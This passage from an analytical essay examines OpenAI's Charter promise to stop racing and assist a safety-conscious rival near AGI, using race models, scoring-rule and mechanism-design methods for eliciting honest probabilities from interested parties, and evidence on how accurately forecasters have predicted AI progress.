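The disaster term is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it cancels out of the difference between the two payoffs, which is (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*. A player prefers to go first whenever this difference is positive, however terrible the disaster would be. For example, if *V* = 10, π = 0.5, *D* = 20, *I* = 1 and *S* = 0, going first is worth −6 and coming second −10. Both players would be better off if nobody deployed, which is worth 0, but each would rather deploy than let the other do so. Tan calls this the "suicide region".

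The result depends on each player believing that the other will deploy if it doesn't. If a player expects that nobody else will deploy, it weighs the full harm of a disaster. Tan argues that if monitoring reliably shows that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leading player can stop worrying about being beaten and weigh the danger properly.

Tan makes the opposite prediction for the end of the race. If a lagging player learns that its rival is nearly ready, it may rush out an unsafe system, which he calls "breakout". He argues for both predictions in words and doesn't derive them from his equations, so they deserve less weight than the result about disaster costs. But the second prediction is the relevant one for the Charter clause, which applies only when the rival is nearly ready.

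| | Main assumption | Monitoring shows the rival is far away | Monitoring shows the rival is close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The highest score always wins | The leader can afford to be careful | The leader gives up most of its safety |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Luck can beat a higher score | Both sides compete less | Both cut safety, by a lot if the race is decisive |
| Tan | The winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster hurts both players equally | The leader takes its time | The follower may deploy an unsafe system first |

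The disagreement about information is therefore smaller than it first appears. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. average over many possible gaps between competitors when they compare openness with secrecy, while Tan considers one stage of the race at a time. All three expect trouble when two competitors know they are close and both keep going. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

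In practice, a developer may also learn late that a rival is close. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that competitors see a company's internal capabilities only after a delay, when the company deploys them.

Nobody has fitted these models to real developers, or measured OpenAI's enmity towards Anthropic or how decisive the AI race is. The assumption that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ was chosen to simplify the algebra. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) does calibrate its model, but to illustrative targets rather than causal estimates. The percentages above show whether a change in information or competition raises or lowers the danger, provided the assumptions are roughly right, but they don't measure how dangerous the actual race is.

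### Keeping the promise, early or late

An example with illustrative numbers shows when OpenAI would gain by honouring the clause. Suppose OpenAI values its own safe AGI at 100, anyone else's safe AGI at 50 and a disaster at 0. If it keeps racing, it has a 30 percent chance of being first, and there is a 40 percent chance that whoever is first causes a disaster. Racing then has an expected value of 0.6 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50) = 39.

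If OpenAI stops early, the rival has plenty of time for testing, but OpenAI may have backed the wrong project. In that case, a third company builds AGI with the same 40 percent chance of disaster. Waiting lets OpenAI be sure it has picked the right project, but by the time it stops, the rival has already taken most of the shortcuts.

| When OpenAI stops | Chance that the rival is the one to build AGI | Chance of disaster if it is | Overall chance of disaster | Value to OpenAI |
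|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 5% | 26% | 37 |
| In between | 80% | 10% | 16% | 42 |
| Late | 100% | 30% | 30% | 35 |
| Never | – | – | 40% | 39 |

Everyone else is safer whenever OpenAI stops, but OpenAI gains only in the middle case. With a late trigger, OpenAI does better by breaking its promise to stop, even though keeping the promise would cut the chance of disaster by a quarter.

An early trigger looks better if OpenAI can reverse the stop. If it could restart after backing the wrong project and regain its original prospects, worth 39, stopping early would be worth about 42 instead of 37. Restarting doesn't help a late trigger, because the shortcuts have already happened by then. But the clause also requires OpenAI to assist the rival, and a company that has lent out its engineers and computers can't easily restart. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, as *Cooperating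 against Catastrophe* describes it, treats stopping as irreversible.

Whether OpenAI would keep its promise also depends on its own chance of being first. In the middle case, it would stop if that chance were 10 percent, because racing would be worth 33, but it would break its promise if the chance were 45 percent, because racing would be worth 43.5. So OpenAI would find the promise easiest to keep when it was far behind, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' formula suggests that stopping would do the least good.

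For stopping to be the better choice, OpenAI also has to place enough value on the rival's success. If it valued a rival's safe AGI at 40 instead of 50, racing would beat stopping in every row. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an extreme case in which an actor's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. Anyone who pauses alone is worse off if the opponent keeps racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by contrast, allows the cost of losing control of the technology to exceed the benefit of winning, which can make a pause in an actor's own interest.

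The Charter's requirement that the rival be safety-conscious matters because a player who thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It equals *D* times the difference between the two probabilities of safety, so it is negative if the rival is the safer one. In the earlier illustration, going first was worth −6 to a player with a 50 percent chance of safe AGI. If the rival's chance is 80 percent, coming second is worth −4, so the player should stand aside. But companies rarely believe that a competitor is safer. Tan observes that the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have all justified racing by claiming to be the more responsible developer.

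Sharing the prize for winning would also help. Tan proposes this because he doubts that voluntary pauses, which leave the prize unchanged, can work. If the first and second players each get half, the advantage of going first disappears. With the illustrative numbers above, a 48 percent share for the player in second place would be enough to delay deployment until deploying benefited the two players together. Under the Charter clause, OpenAI promises to help the leading project but gets no right to anything in return, although a case-by-case agreement could provide one.

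Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can be self-enforcing because each side can punish cheating by resuming the race. But when the rewards of winning are high, it works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small. Under the Charter clause, the follower both stops and helps the leader, so it has less to lose by breaking the deal and, once its resources are gone, less power to punish the leader for breaking it.

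### Rushing to the threshold

The promise of assistance creates a new prize for the first qualifying project to reach a 50 percent chance of success. Suppose a rival has a hazard rate of 0.30 a year, giving it a 45 percent chance of success within two years. By dropping some safety tests, it could raise the rate to 0.36 and the chance to 51 percent. OpenAI would then have to stop competing and help. If that help raised the rate by half, to 0.54, the rival's chance would rise to 66 percent. Dropping the tests would therefore raise the rival's chance by 21 points in total, only six of them directly, and would also remove a competitor.

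A rival that did this ought to fail the condition about being safety-conscious, if OpenAI found out. Looking at the rival's safety record over the previous two years, not just on the day of the estimate, would make a last-minute rush less rewarding. Phasing in the assistance as the estimate rose from, say, 40 to 60 percent would also help, because a small gain in speed would bring only a little extra assistance. Neither measure would deal with a rival that exaggerated its chances.

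### Leaving one company in charge

The most serious objection to the clause is that, if it works, one company gets AGI with its main competitor's help. This could conflict with OpenAI's commitment, also in the Charter, to avoid unduly concentrating power. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if AGI confers a "decisive strategic advantage", whoever controls it could take control over everyone else, and it counts the malicious use of such an AGI among the catastrophic risks. This could happen even with an AGI that is perfectly safe in the sense these race models use, because it could be doing exactly what its owner wanted.

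One reply is that a race wouldn't prevent domination. If winning brings domination, somebody will dominate whether or not OpenAI stops, and in a race it may be whoever skipped the most tests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest another reply. They doubt that the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers, and other developers might catch up.

These replies are hard to combine. If the winner can dominate everyone, the clause does little to reduce competition, which would end anyway, but the outcome depends heavily on the character of the company OpenAI helps. If the winner can't dominate, the leader is less frightening, but a continued race might have left several companies with AGI, and the clause would reduce their number. The first reply is also weaker than it seems, because a company still racing can at least withhold its help from a leader it has come to distrust.

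OpenAI could answer part of the objection by asking for seats on the leading project's board, a share of the proceeds or a veto over certain uses of the system in return for its help. But a company with AGI and no close competitor would have little reason to keep such promises, so OpenAI would need these rights in force before it handed over its staff and computers.

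## Getting an honest probability from people with a stake in the answer

A rival that wants OpenAI's engineers and computers can exaggerate how close it is to AGI, and OpenAI, which would rather keep competing, can say that the rival is further away. Two years may pass before anyone can show that either was wrong.

### Who gains from which answer

OpenAI made the promise, so it gains from a low estimate. If its own experts think the rival has a 60 percent chance of success within two years and it reports 49 percent, it keeps its staff, its computers and its chance of being first.

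The leading project has reasons both to overstate and to understate its chance of success. A high estimate brings OpenAI's help, removes a competitor and impresses investors. A low estimate may keep regulators away and keep other developers from rushing, which the race models predict they will do when they learn that a rival is close. The same project could tell investors that AGI is two years away and tell a regulator that it is ten years away.

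Other fields have the same problem. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes) gives the example of a city that asks climate scientists about hurricane risk before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. A scientist with ties to a construction company may overstate the risk, while one who owns property that the barriers would devalue may understate it.

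An estimate is easier to interpret when outsiders know which way its source is biased. If OpenAI put a rival's chance of success at 60 percent, it would have to give up its own work, so outsiders could take the number seriously. They would learn little from an estimate of 45 percent, because OpenAI has a reason to say that whether or not it is true. The leading project's estimates are harder to interpret because outsiders can't easily tell which of its motives is stronger.

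### The Brier rule, with and without a stake

In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist, proposed a way of scoring weather forecasts that can also reward people for honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that a rival will succeed with probability *p* but reports *r*. The forecaster pays a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if the rival succeeds and *r*² if it fails. The expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

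The last term does not depend on what the forecaster reports. The term (*r* − *p*)² is zero if *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by reporting their true belief. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

The derivation assumes that forecasters care only about their average payment. People who dislike risk do better by moving their reports towards 50 percent, where the penalty is the same whatever happens. *Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman et al., 2009) shows how to correct for this, using an experiment in which people judged the future performance of stocks. The distortion is fairly harmless in the Charter's example, because someone who believes the probability is 60 percent would report a lower number, but not one below 50.

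An outside stake can distort the forecast much more. Suppose the forecaster is OpenAI, which believes the probability is 0.60 and saves $1 billion by staying under the threshold. Reporting 0.49 raises its expected penalty by (0.60 − 0.49)² = 0.0121. If OpenAI has put up a scoring stake of *K* dollars and loses a fraction of it equal to the penalty, the lie costs 0.0121*K* dollars on average. OpenAI prefers honesty only if that is more than $1 billion, so *K* must be more than about $83 billion. This is roughly a tenth of OpenAI's value at the time of the Musk trial, and the company would be risking it on one forecast. Giving up the race to AGI would probably cost OpenAI far more than $1 billion, and the necessary scoring stake grows in proportion.

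A small lie adds little to the expected Brier penalty, which is very flat near the true belief, but the forecaster gets the whole saving as soon as the report drops below the threshold. Wüthrich and colleagues prove more generally that if a decision depends at all on reports from people with a stake in it, no finite budget for accuracy payments can guarantee that nobody will manipulate it.

They also show that a given budget creates a stronger incentive for honesty if the payments are concentrated where the decision is most sensitive to the reports. With a single threshold at 50 percent, an extreme version is an even-money bet in which OpenAI receives *K* if its report was on the right side of 50 percent and nothing otherwise. If its true belief is 0.60, honesty earns 0.6*K* on average and a report below 50 percent earns 0.4*K*, so a stake of $5 billion is enough to make honesty the better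 choice.

| OpenAI's true estimate | Brier stake needed to stop it from reporting 49% | Even-money bet needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2,500 billion | $50 billion |
| 55% | $278 billion | $10 billion |
| 60% | $83 billion | $5 billion |
| 70% | $23 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 90% | $6 billion | $1.25 billion |

Both methods fail when the true estimate is only just above the threshold. This failure does little harm if the threshold is set where stopping and racing are about equally good. If that point is 50 percent, for example, the world loses little when a company whose true estimate is 51 percent reports 49.

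Phasing in the assistance would reduce the reward for lying as well as for a last-minute rush. Suppose OpenAI's obligation rises steadily from nothing at 40 percent to the full $1 billion at 60 percent, and OpenAI has put up a Brier stake of $50 billion. If it believes the probability is 60 percent, it does best to report 55 percent, which saves it $250 million in assistance and costs it $125 million in expected penalties. It still has to provide three quarters of the help. With the same stake and a single threshold, it would report 49 percent and provide none. Wüthrich and colleagues find that, for decisions that vary smoothly like this, the unavoidable manipulation grows with the square of the slope and shrinks as the number of forecasters rises.

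### Cancelling the stake

Someone could compensate the company for stopping instead of trying to outweigh its interest in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) calls such a payment scheme a compensation rule. In the example, someone would pay OpenAI $1 billion whenever its estimate obliged it to stop. OpenAI would then be equally well off whether it stopped or carried on, so a scoring stake of even $1 million would give it a reason to be honest. The potential payment is $1 billion, compared with the $83 billion that OpenAI would have to put at risk under the Brier rule.

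Charging OpenAI $1 billion whenever its estimate let it continue would work just as well, and nobody would have to pay OpenAI. But a company would refuse to take part unless a government could force it to.

Either version requires someone to know how much OpenAI stands to lose. Boutilier shows that if the payer knows each of the company's possible gains and losses only to within a certain range, the company can gain up to twice that range by misreporting. A range of $200 million would allow a gain of up to $400 million. OpenAI would also have a reason to exaggerate its losses, since they determine the payment. A share in the leading project's profits might be easier to agree on than a cash sum and could also reduce the incentive to race, but it too would have to match what OpenAI was giving up.

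Keeping the threshold secret is cheaper. A company that doesn't know whether the threshold is 45 or 55 percent can't tell how far it has to distort its report. Boutilier finds that this reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it. Secrecy would also defeat much of the purpose of agreeing on a trigger in advance, because outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had met its own condition.

In Boutilier's main example, a mayor wants a rain forecast before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Her choice doesn't affect the weather, so she can check the forecast afterwards whichever place she picks. By contrast, OpenAI's decision to stop or carry on would change the rival's chance of success.

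### When the decision determines which forecast anyone can check

The forecasts of the rival's chance with and without OpenAI's help therefore can't both be tested. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes that ordinary proper scoring rules don't produce honest reports in this situation. They can fail even when the forecaster has no outside stake.

Suppose a forecaster cares only about the score, and believes that the rival has a 45 percent chance of success without help and a 90 percent chance with it. The trigger applies to the unassisted chance, so OpenAI keeps competing if the forecaster reports honestly. The expected Brier penalty on the 45 percent forecast is 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 55 percent for the unassisted chance, OpenAI stops competing and helps the rival. The false forecast then can't be scored, and the expected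 penalty on the honest 90 percent forecast is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. The forecaster expects a better score from lying because the lie leads OpenAI to the action whose result is easier to predict.

When the forecasters do have a stake, the leading project benefits most. The outcome will eventually provide evidence for or against a low forecast from OpenAI. But if the leading project exaggerates its forecast and OpenAI stops competing as a result, nobody can check that forecast, so the project risks no more by claiming 95 percent than by claiming 55.

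Economists know this weakness from decision markets, in which people trade on what will happen if an organisation makes a particular decision. The organiser cancels trades on any option the organisation doesn't take. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that traders can therefore drive down an option's price at no cost if the organisation then rejects it.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike gives forecasters the right incentives (*Joint Scoring Rules*, 2024). Researchers have since found several ways around this result, but each has a drawback.

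Chen and Kash (2011) proposed making the decision partly random. OpenAI might follow the trigger 95 percent of the time and do the opposite the other 5 percent. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes a payment rule in which the decision-maker divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action it took. If OpenAI takes an action that had a 5 percent chance, the score for that forecast is multiplied by 20. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, and the same calculation gives 1 for the other action, both forecasts have equal expected weight, and the forecaster can't gain by steering OpenAI towards the action whose outcome is easier to predict.

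The drawback, as Wang and Pfeiffer note, is that the decision-maker must sometimes take an action that is worse according to the forecasts. In one case out of 20, OpenAI would race a careful rival that was probably about to build AGI, or lend its engineers to a company that was nowhere near building it. A board of directors seems unlikely to obey such a lottery. If forecasters expected the board to ignore it, they would again have an incentive to lie.

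In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a decision-maker who consults an expert and remains free to take the best option. They find that the expert can have a strict incentive to report honestly only which action is best and how good its results will be on average, judged by the decision-maker's own goals. The payment schemes that achieve this amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's project.

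Suppose an expert can buy shares that pay $100 each if the world gets safe AGI within ten years. The expert thinks the chance is 40 percent if OpenAI races and 60 percent if it stops. An expert with this view who owns shares will recommend stopping. If the expert can buy a few shares at each price from $1 to $100, they will buy at every price up to $60, which reveals their 60 percent estimate.

OpenAI can learn from this whether stopping is better, which is arguably the right question. But it can't learn the rival's chance of success without help, which is the number required to apply the Charter's example. The shares also need a payout that everyone can agree on, and there isn't one yet for "safe AGI". Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when there are several experts, the mechanism shouldn't let any of them profit if the project goes badly. An ordinary competitor of the leading project stands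 to gain in roughly that way.

*Joint Scoring Rules* instead proposes making forecasters compete for zero-sum scores. The decision-maker judges each option by the most favourable forecast received for it. If one forecaster understates the merits of the better option, another can improve their own score by describing it accurately. This removes the incentive Othman and Sandholm identified, but it requires a second forecaster who won't collude and who knows as much as the first, and few people outside the leading project would know enough.

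Wang and Pfeiffer avoid the missing outcome by scoring forecasts against proxies that the decision-maker can observe whatever it decides. For instance, a forecaster might predict how a rival's next model will do on an agreed set of tasks, with results due before OpenAI has to choose. The score is useful only to the extent that those tasks are related to AGI.

None of these schemes removes the leading project's power over the outcome. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models two people who can bet on a result and also vote on it, and finds that someone who has pushed the price above one half will vote to make the event happen. Similarly, a project that had forecast failure could delay its announcement until the twenty-fifth month.

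### Scoring people against each other's answers

If nobody can observe the outcome, it may still be possible to compare people's answers with each other. In Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method Drazen Prelec published in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. Answers score highly if they turn out to be more common than people predicted, and accurate predictions earn a separate score.

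Suppose 100 engineers at the leading project say whether its chance of success is above one half. Sixty say yes, but the engineers had predicted, on average (using a geometric mean), that only 40 would. Each "yes" earns ln(60/40) = 0.41 points and each "no" earns ln(40/60) = −0.41. The engineers have a reason to answer honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An engineer who privately believes "yes" should therefore expect that answer to be more common than the group as a whole predicts.

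Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method in several studies, mainly with questions about what people recognised. According to *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), Frank and co-authors found in 2017 that the method made answers to online surveys more honest. Such surveys are very different from asking engineers for a probability that could win their employer a competitor's computers.

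The engineers could also agree in advance to answer "no" and to predict that everyone else will too. Each "no" would then earn ln(100/100) = 0 and every prediction would be perfect, so nobody would lose points by going along with the lie.

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, uses one person's report to forecast another's. For example, two engineers might each see part of the evidence on a training run and privately judge it good or bad. If one sees good evidence, there is a 70 percent chance that the other does too. If one sees bad evidence, the chance that the other sees good evidence is 30 percent. The organiser treats a report of "good" as a 70 percent forecast that the other engineer will say "good", and a report of "bad" as a 30 percent forecast, then uses the Brier rule to score the forecast against what the other engineer says.

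If both are honest, each has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. An engineer who saw good evidence and said "bad" would raise this by (0.7 − 0.3)², to 0.37. So each engineer does best by being honest, as long as the other is honest. But if both always say "bad", each forecast gives a 30 percent chance that the other will say "good", which never happens, and the penalty is only 0.3² = 0.09. They therefore score better by colluding than by telling the truth, even without any incentive from their employer. This version also requires the organiser to know the 70 and 30 percent figures in advance.

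More elaborate versions of peer prediction make collusion harder, but Wüthrich and colleagues knew of no model that had dealt with outside stakes. In *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds*, Riley (2015) studied whether people's predictions of each other's opinions could reveal the right answer when a biased majority is wrong. He found conditions under which such methods are no more accurate than a majority vote.

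### The experiments on reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring is the simplest of these methods and has the most relevant experimental evidence. An organiser divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewards each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. If every forecaster expects the others to work hard and be accurate, the best way to predict that median is to work out the right answer.

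Karger and colleagues first tested this on questions that did have answers. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people, recruited online, to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned these people to three groups. They also recruited 17 "superforecasters", who had been among the most accurate participants in an earlier forecasting tournament.

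| Group | People | How to win a prize | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | By lottery | −0.34 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Be close to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | Be close to the actual result | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Be close to the actual result | −0.87 |

The errors are in standard deviations from the control group's average. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring (p = 0.40 for the difference) and clearly better than the lottery (p = 0.001). On a second measure, which accounted for how people spread their probabilities, it did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03). That is a good result for a method that can be used before the outcome is known. But the participants were trying to match a panel that was more accurate than they were, and someone would have to find such a panel for AGI.

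The second study is closer to OpenAI's problem because it involved forecasts about choices whose results nobody could later observe. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year under current policies and each of 13 alternatives, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

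They forecast the number of deaths much less accurately. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but the United States had already passed 316,000 by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring would reward two independent teams for agreeing closely even if both were wrong.

Karger and colleagues also asked the participants, anonymously, whether they had been honest. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven put the average difference between their beliefs and their forecasts at 15 percent. With a single threshold of 50 percent, a difference of that size could turn a belief of 55 percent into a forecast below the threshold.

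Participants in these studies had very different incentives from an AI company. In the first study, most received $5 and had a chance of winning $100. Neither study gave participants a reason to want the answer to be high or low. The results therefore show that reciprocal scoring can get careful work out of disinterested people, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it would get the truth out of OpenAI or its rival. Karger and colleagues concede that the method is not "knave-proof".

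It also discourages people from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who has read an important article in an uncommon language. If the other team hasn't seen the article, the forecaster gets a better score by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people independently has a 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent.

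That solution doesn't work for a training result that a company keeps secret, because the other team's chance of finding it is close to zero. In the earlier example, public evidence put a rival's chance at 35 percent, and an unpublished result raised it to 62 percent. An insider scored against outsiders' forecasts would do best by reporting 35 percent. For reciprocal scoring to help, both teams would have to see the confidential evidence.

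In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose the method for questions about catastrophes, which are also hard to score. They acknowledge that the information gains might be modest and limited to the next one to five years. A two-year window would at least fall within that range.

### Asking people who have nothing to gain

It would be simpler to take the estimate from people who don't care whether OpenAI stops. The Brier rule then works as intended, and modest prizes may be enough to make people think hard. Wüthrich and colleagues find that if forecasters have no stake of their own but a company might bribe them, a large enough budget for accuracy payments can prevent manipulation entirely by making the bribes too expensive to be worthwhile.

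Most AI experts have a stake in the answer, though. Former employees may still own shares, and academics may depend on a company for research money or hope to work there. Suppose a current OpenAI employee owns $2 million of its shares and expects them to lose a tenth of their value, or $200,000, if OpenAI stops competing. If the employee believes the probability is 60 percent, they would need a Brier stake of about $16.5 million to prefer reporting 60 percent to reporting 49 percent.

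The companies could still take part if the rule limited their influence. Suppose OpenAI, the leading project and one neutral forecaster each give a number, and the trigger uses the median. If OpenAI says 5 percent, the leading project says 95 and the neutral forecaster says 60, the median is 60, and neither company can change it by exaggerating further. Either could move an average that way. But the median fails if the leading project also wants a low number, perhaps to avoid regulation. If it says 20 percent, the median is 20, and the neutral forecaster's 60 has no effect. To prevent this, neutral forecasters would have to outnumber the companies.

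Neutral forecasters wouldn't know how an unfinished training run was going, whether a new method still worked on larger models, or how much computing power the project had set aside for its next attempt. A company could show them this evidence without giving them its own probability, but it would choose what to show. A leading project could present its best results to attract help, or its failures to avoid regulation. An agreement could reduce this problem by listing in advance the results that the project must hand over every quarter, whether they are good or bad.

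Outsiders who are given the documents might still misjudge them. Engineers who have watched several training runs fail may recognise the early signs of another failure, or know that an impressive score came from a trick that won't work again. Interviews could bring out some of this knowledge, but the engineers would still own shares in the project.

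## How accurate forecasters have been about AI, and what they say now

Forecasters can be wrong even when they have nothing to gain. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve forecasts, held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored their predictions on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

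Both groups expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that later occurred. Three of those results are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
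|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did less badly than the superforecasters, but the four results are weaker evidence than they seem. Each group probably made a single mistake about how fast language models would improve, which made all four of its forecasts less accurate. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four occurring would have been one in 32,000 under the superforecasters' probabilities and one in 500 under the experts'.

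The superforecasters and experts weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, though the institute found no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The median's advantage over individuals is a fair reason to base a trigger on a panel's median. Neither simple rule helps with forecasting AGI, which has no past values to extend.

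The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about dangers up to 2100. A good short-term record therefore didn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. One of the tournament's AGI questions will be settled in 2030, based on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

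### The record since 2025

People who follow AI closely have done better over shorter periods. For a survey about 2025, the publication AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through its newsletter and X. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3 model.

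| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
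| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except for one large miss on computer security. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Revenue grew about 4.8 times, but many respondents had assumed it would double or triple, as in earlier years, and had started from an outdated figure. The forecasters also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

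Epoch AI found no significant difference in how accurately people forecast benchmark scores between those who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later, which agrees with the tournament's results. Two forecasters can predict next year's test scores equally well and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, of scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Replacing a few members of a small panel could therefore change its overall forecast substantially.

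AI has already caught up with some of the panel's forecasts. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, members predicted AI's time horizon at the end of the year, meaning the length of the longest tasks a model can complete with 80 percent success, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had put the longest horizon at 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

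Forecasts about mathematics look worse. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. The panel's median expert was more optimistic, giving a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the proof.

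Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, while experts had come closer and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He has a stake in this conclusion, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he also reports his own errors, which were all underestimates. For example, he had forecast a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, and AI had reached 94 percent by September.

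One exception is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a research group called the AI Futures Project, which described faster progress than has occurred. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of its pace. Another is a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists forecast 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the survey and found that their expectations had been about right overall. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. OpenAI defined AGI by economically valuable work, so being right about the economy partly offsets the wrong forecasts of test scores.

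Forecasters have not underestimated AI by a consistent amount. The 2025 survey was almost exactly right about hard mathematics, too high on software repairs and far too low on revenue. This record doesn't support a fixed correction to an agreement's threshold, such as setting it at 35 percent instead of 50 to allow for underestimation.

### How long it would take to prove calibration

Suppose someone suspects that 65 percent of the events a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance actually happen. If so, the error would matter, because OpenAI could keep competing with a rival that had a 65 percent chance of success.

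If the forecaster is right, the share of events that happen in *n* independent questions will vary around one half with a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. A conventional test asks for a result at least 1.96 standard errors away. The difference to be detected is 0.15, so

1.96 × 0.5/√*n* = 0.15, which gives *n* = (0.98/0.15)² ≈ 43.

A count of 28 out of 43 would roughly meet this standard. But 43 questions aren't really enough, because a forecaster whose true rate is 65 percent will come out below 65 percent about half the time, and so pass as well calibrated. It takes about 85 questions to raise the chance of catching the error to 80 percent.

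The Charter's question takes two years to settle. Asking 43 such questions one after another would take 86 years. Asking them all at once takes two, but AI questions tend to go right or wrong together, as the four in the 2022 tournament did. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then *n* questions carry only as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)
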